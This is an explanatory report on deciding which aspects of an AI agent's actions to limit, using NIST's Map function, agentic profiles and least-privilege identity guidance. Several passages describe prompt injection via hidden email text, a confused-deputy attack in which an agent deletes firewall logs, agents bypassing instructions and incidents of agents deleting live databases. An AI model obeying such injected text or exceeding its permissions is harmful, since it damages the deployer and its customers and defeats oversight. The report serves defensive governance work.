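# Choosing which parts of an AI agent's actions to limit, based on deployment risk

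## Agents, actions and the limits placed on them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, process claims and update records. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own setting and is responsible for what it does there. An agent restricted in everything it does would not be worth running, so the deployer has to choose what to limit: the tools and data the agent can reach, the size and permanence of its actions, their running totals, or how much it can do before a person approves. Deployers usually base that choice on an assessment of deployment risk, the kind of work that the Map function covers in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

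### From a request to a tool call

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for deployers, in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May. The January version lists the parts of a typical agent: a language model that plans, written instructions, a memory, and tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to search a database, edit a file or make a payment.

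Suppose an employee asks an agent to tell a supplier that Thursday's delivery is fine. The software around the model, usually called the harness, passes the request to the model with a description of each available tool. The model then produces a structured call made up of a tool's name and its parameters, in this case `create_draft` with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness checks the call and forwards it to the mail service. The service checks that the caller has permission, stores the draft and returns a result. The model then either makes another call or stops.

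A structured call is easier to police than the same operation performed by clicking through a screen because, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the service can authenticate the caller, validate the parameters and record the request. The paper separates the action the model proposes, the harness's policy decision and the service's final authorisation. A deployer can place a limit at either of the last two. A call that passes both can still be wrong, for example if it uses a valid address that belongs to a different supplier. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "intended action" for a call that an agent has produced but no other system has received. This is the last point at which a limit can prevent an effect instead of someone having to repair it afterwards.

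### An action as a list of attributes

To limit actions, a deployer needs a way to describe them. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper, write an action as a list of six items: operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. For choosing limits a slightly different list is handier: type, tool, target, amount, recipient, data class, time and approval status. The email to the supplier then looks like this:

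(draft, mail tool, sales mailbox, one message, supplier, ordinary business data, Tuesday 10:14, not approved)

Each position in the list is a *dimension*, one attribute by which actions differ and on which a deployer can limit them. The *action space* is the set of all actions the agent could take in a given deployment, so every such list that its tools make possible. (IMDA uses the term more narrowly, for the range of actions an agent is permitted to take, which depends on such things as the tools it may use.) A *limit* is a rule that rules out some values on one dimension, or some combinations of values on several. The *operating envelope* is the set of actions that remains permitted once all limits apply, with the conditions for approval. If A is the action space, and each limit L is true of the actions it lets through, the envelope is

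E = { a ∈ A : L₁(a) and L₂(a) and … and Lₙ(a) }

An action that fails a single limit is outside.

An email agent that may draft but not send has one limit, which is that the first dimension, the action's type, must be "read" or "draft". If "draft" in the list above is changed to "send" and the other seven entries stay the same, the action falls outside the envelope. The deployer could also write the limit over two dimensions, so that the type may be "send" only when the approval status is "approved". The envelope would then include sent messages, but only those that a person has looked at.

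Tightening a limit can shrink the envelope but never enlarge it. Armesto and Kolb prove this for their own version, provided the action space stays fixed. That condition matters in practice because deployers add tools. If a deployer gives the email agent a web browser that is logged in to the same mailbox, the agent can open the webmail page and click "send". A limit that covers only the mail tool's send function does not apply to that click.

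Other proposals include more in the envelope than a set of permitted actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds the subject areas in which an agent may reason, safety properties that must hold in every run, and the agent's level of autonomy.

### Ability, permission and independence

An agent's action space is everything it can do. Its operating envelope is the part of the action space it is permitted to use, and its *independence* is measured by the part of the envelope where it can act without a person's prior approval. For example, an email agent with full access to an account can read, draft, send and delete. Its deployer might permit it to read and draft without approval, to send only after approval, and never to delete. The operating envelope then includes reading, drafting and sending, but the agent's independence covers only reading and drafting.

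Confusing ability with permission leads to weak limits. If a deployer writes "do not send" into the instructions but leaves the send function connected, the agent is no longer permitted to send but still can, so the limit depends on the model following the instruction. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends that, where feasible, a second mechanism should enforce important prohibitions independently of the agent's own interpretation. The framework is a proposal without empirical validation, and its worked example is a fictional bank, but this recommendation does not depend on the rest of the method.

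Confusing permission with independence also hides decisions that the deployer should make openly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. The same coding agent can ask before each step or run through many steps from a single prompt. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. An order for $8,000 falls within that permission, but the agent can't place it independently because the compliance clearance for that order has not arrived.

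A single label for the whole agent doesn't show how limits differ between its actions. Cuneo and colleagues offer a scale of five levels, from an agent that only retrieves and summarises to one that coordinates broad tasks under supervision. But they treat the level as a summary and use the envelope to determine what the agent may do. For example, their banking assistant may look up accounts freely, but the client must approve each payment.

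### The candidate dimensions

Shajari lists eleven components of an agent's authority, including resources, value limits, delegation rights, approval requirements and expiry, and notes that the list is not exhaustive. The components are not independent. For example, the highest acceptable order value may depend on which financial instrument the agent is trading. The table below lists the dimensions a deployer is most likely to consider. Example limits from published work are labelled with the name of that work, and the others are illustrations.

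| Dimension | Example limit | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A coding assistant has no web search (IMDA) | Hostile instructions in web pages reach the agent |
| Type of action | Read and draft, but never send or delete | Unwanted messages and changes |
| Target | Change a development branch, not the live system (Armesto and Kolb) | Damage to services in use |
| Data class | No health or payment data | Leaks of sensitive information |
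| Recipient | Addresses inside the company only | Disclosure to outsiders |
| Amount | At most $10,000 per order (Shajari) | A large loss from one action |
| Blast radius (how many systems, records or people one action can affect) | At most 50 records per edit | One error spreading across a database |
| Frequency | At most 30 calls a minute | Overload of connected systems |
| Running total (a cumulative limit) | At most $50,000 of orders a day, over all agents | Small losses that add up |
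| Reversibility (how far, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an effect) | Place a hold on a fare, but do not buy the ticket (Armesto and Kolb) | Permanent mistakes |
| Time | Access ends when the task ends | Use of permissions that no longer have a purpose |
| Delegation | No handing of tasks to other agents | Actions by agents that nobody has assessed |
| Approval | The client approves each payment (Cuneo and colleagues) | Errors that a reviewer can catch |

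### Why a deployer has to choose

Even a careful deployer has reason not to limit all of these. An agent with 10 tools, 20 target systems, 5 data classes and 4 groups of recipients has up to 4,000 combinations, before counting amounts or times. Nobody will rule on 4,000 cases one by one, so deployers limit whole dimensions, which also blocks harmless actions.

The first drawback of limiting an agent is therefore that it becomes less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that an agent with a locked-down scope is more controllable but far less general purpose. It recommends such agents for straightforward work such as checking claims documents or giving standard answers to customers. Much of the demand seems to be for other kinds of work. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to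 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use, with the rest going to tools that only read or analyse. General-purpose tools such as browser control drove the rise. Stein measured use by downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools, so the percentages are a proxy. Still, a deployer that permits only narrow, read-only tools probably gives up a good part of what people want agents for.

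Limits also differ in how much engineering work they take. Capping a single order only requires comparing it with one number, but capping a day's orders across several agents requires a shared counter that stays correct while all of them are trading. Cuneo and colleagues ask teams to justify every added layer of control against the delay, expense, complexity and new ways of failing it adds.

Approval takes staff time. If an agent proposes 500 consequential actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, or about two full-time people. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It also warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well so far. If so, each approval step may become less valuable as the deployer adds more.

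Finally, some dimensions of an agent's actions cannot be limited directly. Shajari concedes that encoding a requirement does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it, and puts many social and ethical requirements in this group. For the email agent, a program can check the recipient against a list of approved addresses, but it cannot reliably tell whether the draft misleads the reader. A deployer worried about misleading emails has to limit something observable instead, such as who receives them or whether a person reads them first.

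### Deployment risk

*Deployment risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm from a particular agent, given its access and the setting where it is deployed. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The simplest such function is their product.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 customer requests a month and misreads the account in 1% of them, or ten a month. (All figures here are invented.) As a read-only assistant, it shows each wrong answer to an employee, who spends $5 worth of time checking it, so the expected loss is $50 a month. As an agent that edits records, it writes each error into the customer's account, where finding and repairing it costs $200, so the expected loss is $2,000 a month. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, and the fortyfold difference comes entirely from what the agent can change. This is why Cuneo and colleagues hold that evaluating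 the model alone cannot settle whether either deployment is justified.

The calculation also helps to compare limits. If the deployer bars the agent from editing billing fields, the average repair might cost $20, and the expected loss drops to $200. If instead an employee approves every edit and catches half the errors, the loss drops to $1,000. At a minute each, the approvals also take about 17 hours a month. Barring billing edits looks much better, unless they are the agent's main purpose.

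IMDA's lists of risk factors also separate impact from likelihood. Sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse raise the impact. A complex task and a high level of autonomy raise the likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, and can also pick up prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read) from them. Limiting external access may therefore reduce both impact and likelihood.

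Expected loss can mislead because it is an average. A 1 in 10,000 chance each month of deleting a database worth $2 million also has an expected loss of $200, the same as the agent that cannot touch billing fields, but few deployers would regard the two as equivalent. A deployer's *risk tolerance* is how much risk it has decided to accept, and it may reasonably accept frequent small repairs while refusing the risk of a rare disaster.

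Read-only access still carries some risk. An assistant that reads confidential files can disclose them to the wrong user, and an employee can act on a bad recommendation. But the two deployments do differ in risk. Stein cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces them to tools that allowed irreversible actions. On this account, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that misbehavior causes harm.

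### Where practitioners disagree

There are three main views on what to limit first. The first is to limit access by giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires, which is the security rule of least privilege. The second is to limit consequences by capping the size of actions and blocking irreversible ones, whatever tool the agent uses. The third is to limit independence by deciding which actions should wait for a person's approval. Three questions are disputed under all of these views. Do limits that work individually still work in combination, when an agent can take many small permitted steps? Should a deployer derive limits from each use case or take them from a standard list? Can an assessment before deployment find the limits that matter, or do they become clear only once the agent is at work?

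## How NIST's Map function describes deployment risk

A deployer has to describe an agent's risks before it can say which limits would reduce them. The Map function in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a widely recognised way to do that. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023, when few organisations used agents, and wrote it for all kinds of AI systems. A deployer that works through Map should know what its agent is for, what could go wrong and how badly, but it will probably still have to work out for itself which actions to limit.

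### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. In Map, the organisation establishes the context in which a system will work and identifies its risks. In Measure, it tests and monitors the system for those risks, and in Manage, it allocates resources to them and plans its response. Each function has numbered subcategories (18 in Map), each describing a result the organisation should achieve, such as a documented risk tolerance.

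NIST expects most users to start with Map once they have Govern in place, but it allows any order and wants users to repeat the functions. Repetition matters more for an agent than for most systems because an agent's risks depend on its access, which the deployer's limits change. The first pass through Map therefore has to assume a provisional set of tools.

### From purpose to impacts

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to update customers' contact details. Customers email the agent, which has tools to look up an account, edit any field in the customer database and send a reply. Eight of the Map subcategories are most relevant to what the retailer should limit. NIST does not discuss dimensions of action, so the links from subcategories to dimensions are this report's interpretation.

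MAP 1.1 covers purpose and setting: the intended uses, the users and their expectations, the relevant laws and the place where the system will work. The purpose helps determine which types of action, targets and data classes to limit. The retailer's agent has no evident need for payment details or order histories, so access to them is an obvious thing to limit. The setting helps determine which recipients to allow. Anyone can email this agent, including people who pretend to be customers, so the retailer may want to let it reply only to the address already on the account. An agent that took requests only from staff would have less need for this limit.

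Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. This mostly affects how tight a limit should be, but a specific statement can also help the organisation choose which dimension to limit. For example, the retailer might accept 20 wrong edits a month but rule that no single error may affect more than 100 customers. This suggests that most edits can go ahead without approval, and that the retailer needs a cap on blast radius. A general statement such as "We have a low tolerance for risk" would not help it make that choice.

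Under MAP 2.1, the deployer defines the system's tasks and the methods that carry them out. NIST's examples of methods are classifiers, generative models and recommenders, which all produce outputs for someone else to use. For an agent, it would be more useful to record the tool calls each task takes. Changing an address, for example, takes one lookup, one edit and one reply. Any tool outside that list needs a separate justification, and an agent that makes 40 edits for one request is doing something other than its task. The deployer can therefore use the task list to help set limits on which tools the agent can call and how often.

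MAP 2.2 calls for information about the system's knowledge limits and about how people will use and oversee its output. Knowledge limits show where errors are likely, and so where approval is worth the staff time. If the agent can't tell apart two customers with the same name, edits could need an employee's approval only when the lookup returns more than one match. The subcategory fits agents imperfectly because it describes documentation that helps people when "making decisions and taking subsequent actions". This wording implies that a person acts on the output, but an agent can edit a record itself.

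The application scope in MAP 3.3 comes closest to an operating envelope. The deployer specifies it based on the system's capability, context and category. "Contact details of retail customers" would be a reasonable scope for this agent, and it narrows the target and the data class. But a written scope does not change what the agent can do. The agent's edit function can write to any field, so the agent could change a customer's credit limit while handling a request about a phone number. The retailer could prevent this by replacing the function with one that accepts only contact fields.

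Under MAP 3.5, the deployer defines, assesses and documents processes for human oversight. These processes affect the approval dimension, and therefore the agent's independence. They can also reveal a need for limits elsewhere, such as on when the agent can act. If one employee approves doubtful edits during office hours and customers write at night, the agent has to either queue those edits until morning or make them without review.

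Under MAP 4.2, the deployer identifies existing controls on the system's components, including components from other companies. The deployer can then see which dimensions already have some protection. If the database logs every change, employees can reverse a wrong edit once they notice it, so reversibility alone gives the retailer little reason to block edits. But nobody can recall a reply sent to a stranger. The mail provider may cap messages at 10,000 a day, but a retailer that expects 50 requests a day would want a much lower cap of its own.

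Finally, MAP 5.1 asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The deployer can draw on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. For the retailer the result might look like this:

| Impact | Likelihood | Cost each time | Expected loss a month | Limit it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the wrong customer's record | 10 a month | $40 | $400 | An employee approves doubtful matches |
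| A fraudster redirects a customer's parcels | Once in 20 months | $6,000 | $300 | The customer confirms by a code sent to the phone number on file |
| One faulty edit overwrites every address and parcels go astray | Once in 2,000 months | $400,000 | $200 | One record per edit |

Wrong edits have the highest expected loss. But overwriting the database is the only event in the table that breaks the retailer's rule about 100 customers, so a cap on records per edit should take priority. The cap would also hardly affect the agent's work, because the task never needs more than one record at a time. The retailer needs both MAP 1.5 and MAP 5.1 to reach that conclusion.

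### Where the choice of limits falls

According to NIST, an organisation that has completed Map should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. If it goes ahead, it should rank the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (MANAGE 1.2). It should then plan and document a response to each high-priority risk that Map identified (MANAGE 1.3). NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting the risk as possible responses.

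Only some of these options would limit the agent. The retailer could avoid parcel fraud by removing the agent's access to addresses, or mitigate it with the phone code. It could also leave the agent's actions unchanged and either buy insurance, which transfers the cost, or accept the loss. Under MANAGE 1.4, the retailer would then document the risk that remains.

The word "limits" appears once in Map's 18 subcategories, in MAP 2.2, where it refers to what the system knows. "Actions" also appears once, in the same subcategory, and refers to what people do. MAP 1.6, under which the organisation elicits system requirements, comes closest to asking for limits on an agent's actions. NIST's example is that the system shall respect its users' privacy, and a deployer could similarly write that the agent shall edit only contact fields. The deployer could also record limits under MAP 3.3, 3.5 or 4.2.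 But in none of these subcategories does NIST ask a deployer to compare the dimensions of an agent's actions and choose which to limit.

Map is most naturally read as supplying the evidence for choosing limits, with the choice itself made under MANAGE 1.3. NIST does not put it this way, and it notes that some elements apply to several functions, so a deployer that sets limits while mapping is not misusing the framework. Two 2026 papers take similar views. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, which proposes software for enforcing rules on agents, says the framework defines control objectives without prescribing mechanisms. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, in a comparison of standards, lists what organisations using the framework still have to work out for agents, including identity, authorisation while the agent runs, and audit.

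This division causes a problem if a deployer follows it too literally. The retailer might rightly refuse to deploy an agent that can edit any field in any number of records, but accept one that can edit only a single record's contact details. If it makes the go/no-go decision before considering limits, it judges an agent that nobody would need to deploy. It can avoid this by doing MAP 5.1 twice, once with all the access the tools give and once with the proposed limits. Suppose the phone code cuts fraud tenfold and the record cap rules out the mass overwrite. The expected loss then falls from $900 a month to $430, so the two limits are worth roughly $470 a month. Many single edits could still do the same damage as a mass overwrite, so the retailer should check that too.

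ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, comes closer than NIST's framework to requiring a deployer to choose which parts of an agent's actions to limit. Clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, requires an organisation to document its rationale for the controls it selects. The retailer would have to write down why it capped records per edit, and an auditor could ask why it had not capped replies. NIST asks for documented controls in MAP 4.2 and documented responses in MANAGE 1.3, but neither subcategory mentions a reason for choosing one control over another. A deployer using NIST's framework could usefully borrow the ISO requirement, but it would still have to find the reasons itself, because the clause doesn't specify which dimensions of an agent's actions matter.

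Some proposals for agents set limits earlier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that a successful risk framework for agents begins with explicit constraints on autonomy, and IMDA treats setting an agent's limits as part of assessing its risks. Setting limits this early avoids the go/no-go problem, but a deployer may set them before it knows what they are supposed to prevent.

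### Profiles for agents

Two organisations have extended NIST's framework to agents. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and their co-authors judged that existing frameworks focus on the model and may miss risks that come from an agent's tools, environment and contact with other agents. They also hold that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions, since combining capabilities can create new threats. For example, the retailer's agent can leak a customer's address by using its lookup and reply functions together, though neither function could leak it alone.

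The profile attaches its recommendations to NIST's own subcategories, so readers can see where it places limits. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's actions by subcategory, with risk tiers under MAP 1.5 and least privilege under MANAGE 1.3. PPC Land also describes human approval for any external communication as part of the profile's Manage guidance. Even a version of the framework written for agents puts these limits in Manage, which fits the interpretation above.

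Oversight is an exception, because the Berkeley profile places these limits on an agent's independence in Map. Under MAP 3.5, it recommends checkpoints at which a person reviews the agent's work. A checkpoint can occur after the agent has run unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls, or when there is an event such as a request outside the agent's scope. Elsewhere, the profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. For L4 and L5, it calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role.

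In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, issued a draft profile that adds two exercises to Map, modelling the risks of tool use and mapping the consequences of actions. Both would help a deployer choose limits. In the retailer's case, examining each tool would show that the edit function can change the credit limit. Tracing the consequences of an address change would show that it redirects parcels, which is easy to overlook when the action only changes a few words in a database. A standard Map exercise could find both, but NIST's wording does not lead a deployer to look for them.

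### Do checkpoints come too late?

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (Stanford Law School, 2026) makes the main published objection to the Berkeley profile. It calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls assume away the problem. The checkpoints in MAP 3.5 suppose that an agent acts, pauses and waits. The paper argues that an agent actually searches, calls services and delegates work within a single cycle, so it has already made the decisions that matter by the time it crosses a threshold. It proposes requiring a person's authorisation before specified actions instead.

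This is a good objection to thresholds that count calls or minutes. If the retailer sets a checkpoint after 50 calls and the agent overwrites the database on the third, the checkpoint comes too late to prevent it. A count is a poor measure of how harmful any one call is, and is better suited to catching an agent stuck in a loop.

But there is more room to intervene than the objection implies. The harness can hold any tool call before forwarding it, however fluid the agent's planning, so a checkpoint triggered by an out-of-scope request can act before the request is carried out. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile also recommends other controls that operate in advance. Besides approval of external messages, these include validating an agent's plans before execution and mandatory human review of high-risk actions. The criticism therefore applies to one kind of checkpoint more than to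 the profile as a whole.

Stanford Law School's commentary also criticizes how the Berkeley profile handles scope. The profile acknowledges under MAP 3.3 that an agent's scope can grow and shrink with its objectives, yet it recommends permissions set in advance. The commentary proposes lists of allowed actions and a dry run that compares the agent's intended actions with those the deployer has approved. These controls are sensible, but they also require someone to decide beforehand what is approved, and they differ from ordinary permissions mainly in when the check happens. The commentary's author is also promoting a catalogue of 48 controls, and offers no test in which they outperform the profile's.

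### Whether mapping changes anything

Organisations that follow the framework may not reduce their risks at all. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find out where the process fails. They had the language model GPT-5.5 play four people at a consumer lender (a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system). Each simulated person received the framework and one of three problems, such as staff relying too heavily on the system. The system was either a conventional model that scores loan applications or a copilot, a language model that assists the underwriters. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model scored against a fixed rubric.

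All 120 responses earned full marks for turning the framework's language into work suited to the role. The authors then assessed whether that work had "governance value", meaning it improved the organisation's ability to see, decide on or correct a problem. All 30 responses for the senior executive did, compared with 18 of 30 for the line executive, 6 of 30 for the middle manager and 3 of 30 for the system owner. Only 22 of the 120 responses described a plausible way to reduce risk.

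The results also depended on the type of system. The framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses, but fully fitted the copilot in only 33 of 60. Seventeen responses about the scoring model offered a plausible reduction in risk, compared with five about the copilot. None of the 20 responses about drift in how underwriters used the copilot offered one. Simons and Broniatowski explain that an organisation can adjust the scoring model's thresholds and test results, whereas the copilot's risks arise from how people rely on it.

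These results are weak evidence about real organisations. No actual managers took part, the study covers one industry, and the authors say their scoring is not a validated measure. The gap between roles also follows partly from the design. The rubric gives credit for a connection to someone with the authority to act, and executives are assigned that authority. The authors say the gap reflects who holds authority and doesn't mean that executives reason better. A defender of the framework could add that NIST addresses this in Govern, where it calls for clear lines of communication and makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk.

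Neither of the simulated systems was an agent. An agent should be easier to govern than the copilot in one respect, because the deployer can block specific tool calls, much as it can set the scoring model's thresholds. But an agent that drafts advice for employees has the same problem as the copilot. The finding about authority probably applies to agents more directly. The person who runs the retailer's agent may be the first to notice it editing fields it shouldn't, but may have no power to disconnect a tool that the sales department wants. So the MAP 3.5 record should include the name of someone who can tighten a limit and how that person will hear of the problem.

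### A framework under revision

NIST was still revising version 1.0 in August 2026, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on its website. The known instructions for the revision have little to do with agents. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note in the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Of the eight Map subcategories discussed here, only MAP 1.1 mentions anything related to these topics, namely impacts on the planet. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

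NIST has also recommended limits on agents in guidance separate from the framework. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). (US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order of September 2026, and the term implies no level of capability.) The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include a structured risk assessment before deployment, least-privilege access and strict lists of permitted network destinations. No Map subcategory includes limits like the last two, which restrict an agent's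 tools, data and targets.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has also moved permitted use closer to the start of the process. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" first, before risk classification and human oversight. A bank that has completed only MAP 1.1 would have documented its agent's purpose but would still need to specify what the agent may do.

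## The case for limiting access first

Security specialists usually decide which tools, data, networks and credentials an agent can reach before they consider how large its actions may be or which ones need approval. They are applying the rule of least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, explains that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

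### No prediction needed

The main argument is that nobody has to predict whether an agent will do something it cannot do. Suppose the retailer's contact-details agent also has a function that deletes customer accounts. The expected monthly loss from wrongful deletions is

n × p × c

where n is the number of requests a month, p is the chance that the agent wrongly deletes an account while handling one, and c is the cost of a deletion. With 1,500 requests and a cost of $200, the loss is $300 if p is 1 in 1,000, but only 30 cents if p is 1 in a million. The retailer can't easily tell which is right. Even if p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a test of 1,000 requests shows no deletions at all. Nor is p fixed, since anyone who can email the agent can look for wording that raises it. If the retailer removes the function, the loss is zero whatever p is.

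Access limits therefore depend less than other limits on the likelihoods a deployer estimates under MAP 5.1. The deployer can tell from the MAP 2.1 task list alone that this agent never needs to delete an account.

The other argument is that something other than the model can enforce an access limit. A database that blocks deletions does so whether or not the model follows its instructions. The Australian agency and its partners warn that agents may bypass instructions to reach their goals.

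Access limits also contain failures that start in other parts of a system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

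### An identity, a token and a check

To limit access in this way, the deployer first gives the agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it. Many deployers skip this step and let the agent log in as an employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on common mistakes in deploying agents, warns that this lets the agent impersonate the employee and use everything the employee can access. The Australian agency and its partners recommend a register of approved agents, so that services can refuse any agent or key not on it.

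Next, an authorisation server issues the agent a token, a piece of digitally signed data that the agent presents with each request. The retailer's token might contain:

(contact agent, customer database, edit, customer 48213, phone and address fields, expires 10:19)

The quicker alternative is an API key, a fixed string that works like a password for a service. NIST notes that such keys give broad access to anyone who has them. If a thief copies the key to the retailer's database, all 200,000 customer records are exposed until someone notices, whereas copying the token exposes one customer's contact details for a few minutes. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, already supports short-lived, narrow tokens. An extension called DPoP ties each token to a secret key, so a thief needs both.

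Finally, the database decides whether to allow the request, or queries a central policy service for the decision. It allows a request only if the agent is on the register, the token is genuine and has not expired, and the operation, customer and fields all match the token. The decision is deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent to raise the credit limit of customer 50177. The model may follow this instruction and make the call, but the database refuses it because the token covers neither that customer nor that field.

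The database has to repeat this check on every request. In another of the agencies' invented cases, a support agent relies on permissions it obtained at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Something other than the model also has to set the token's contents. If the server issues a token for whichever customer the agent names, hidden text can make the agent name the wrong one. The retailer could have its mail system match each sender to an account and request a token for that account only. A forged sender address would defeat this, so the retailer would still want to confirm changes with a code sent to the customer's phone.

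### NIST's tenets and the joint guidance

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October 2026, Booth and three co-authors published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

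According to Biometric Update's summary, the tenets call for each agent to have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should get involved when the stakes rise, and a record that the agent cannot alter should show what it did.

The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it chooses to try. In the credit-limit example, the model chooses to try the change, and the token and the database determine whether the change is allowed. Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are measures, such as instructions and filters, that steer a model's behaviour.

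Separation does not help if the permission itself is too broad. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in a company's file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. NIST addresses such attacks by combining several tenets, including least privilege and delegation. Here, least privilege would keep the agent from writing to the logs, and delegation rules could require checking the insider's rights as well as the agent's.

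The joint guidance, which NSA (2026) released on 30 April and CISA (2026) announced the next day, is more detailed on privileges. It recommends that deployers:

- limit access to the exact resources, operations and period that a task needs
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use
- withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges

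Two of its examples show that a list of tools is often too coarse, because an agent can have the right tool but no limit on its target. A calendar bot may be able to read every meeting in the company when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant may be able to write to any inbox.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would probably rule out the retailer's agent, which handles home addresses. NIST is more flexible and expects organisations to apply its tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. Under this approach, an agent that reads public price lists would have little need for a token that expires in five minutes.

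This is all expert advice, and neither NIST nor the agencies report measurements of how much harm it prevents. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, describes a similar gap between the fine-grained control people expect and what access systems, which are still maturing, can provide.

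### What products do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys how people set bounds on agents. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, and sorts the mechanisms into five categories.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Products (of 21) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | A person sets boundaries such as permitted directories, services and network ranges | 16 | 4 |
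| Approval during the task | A person accepts or rejects individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | A person writes rules that require or forbid certain behaviour | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | A person marks data or tools as more or less trustworthy | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | A program, usually another model, compares each action with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

Scope limits are the most common mechanism in the 21 products surveyed, but their lead is too small to show that vendors put access first. At least 10 of the products offer both scope limits and approval. Wang and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that bounds set by people are more reliable than automated ones. Vendors may also have chosen bounds set by people because they are easier to build. The survey counts documented features, not prevented incidents.

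The survey describes written policies on five dimensions: who writes the rule, how narrow it is, what enforces it, what form it takes and when it is finalized. Rules cover a whole tool or resource in 9 of the 14 policy layers in products. Rules for individual actions or parameters, which the retailer would need to protect its credit-limit field, appear in only 3 of the 14 products but in 7 of the 13 papers. Developers usually finalize the rules before deployment, and no product generates new ones while the agent works.

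The access-first view depends most on how limits are enforced, which varies by product. In 5 of the 14 policy layers, the rule is only text that the model is supposed to follow. Others use a separate program or the operating system to enforce the rule, but a developer or administrator generally has to set these up. So a deployer can enforce access limits outside the model, but a product's settings may not do so.

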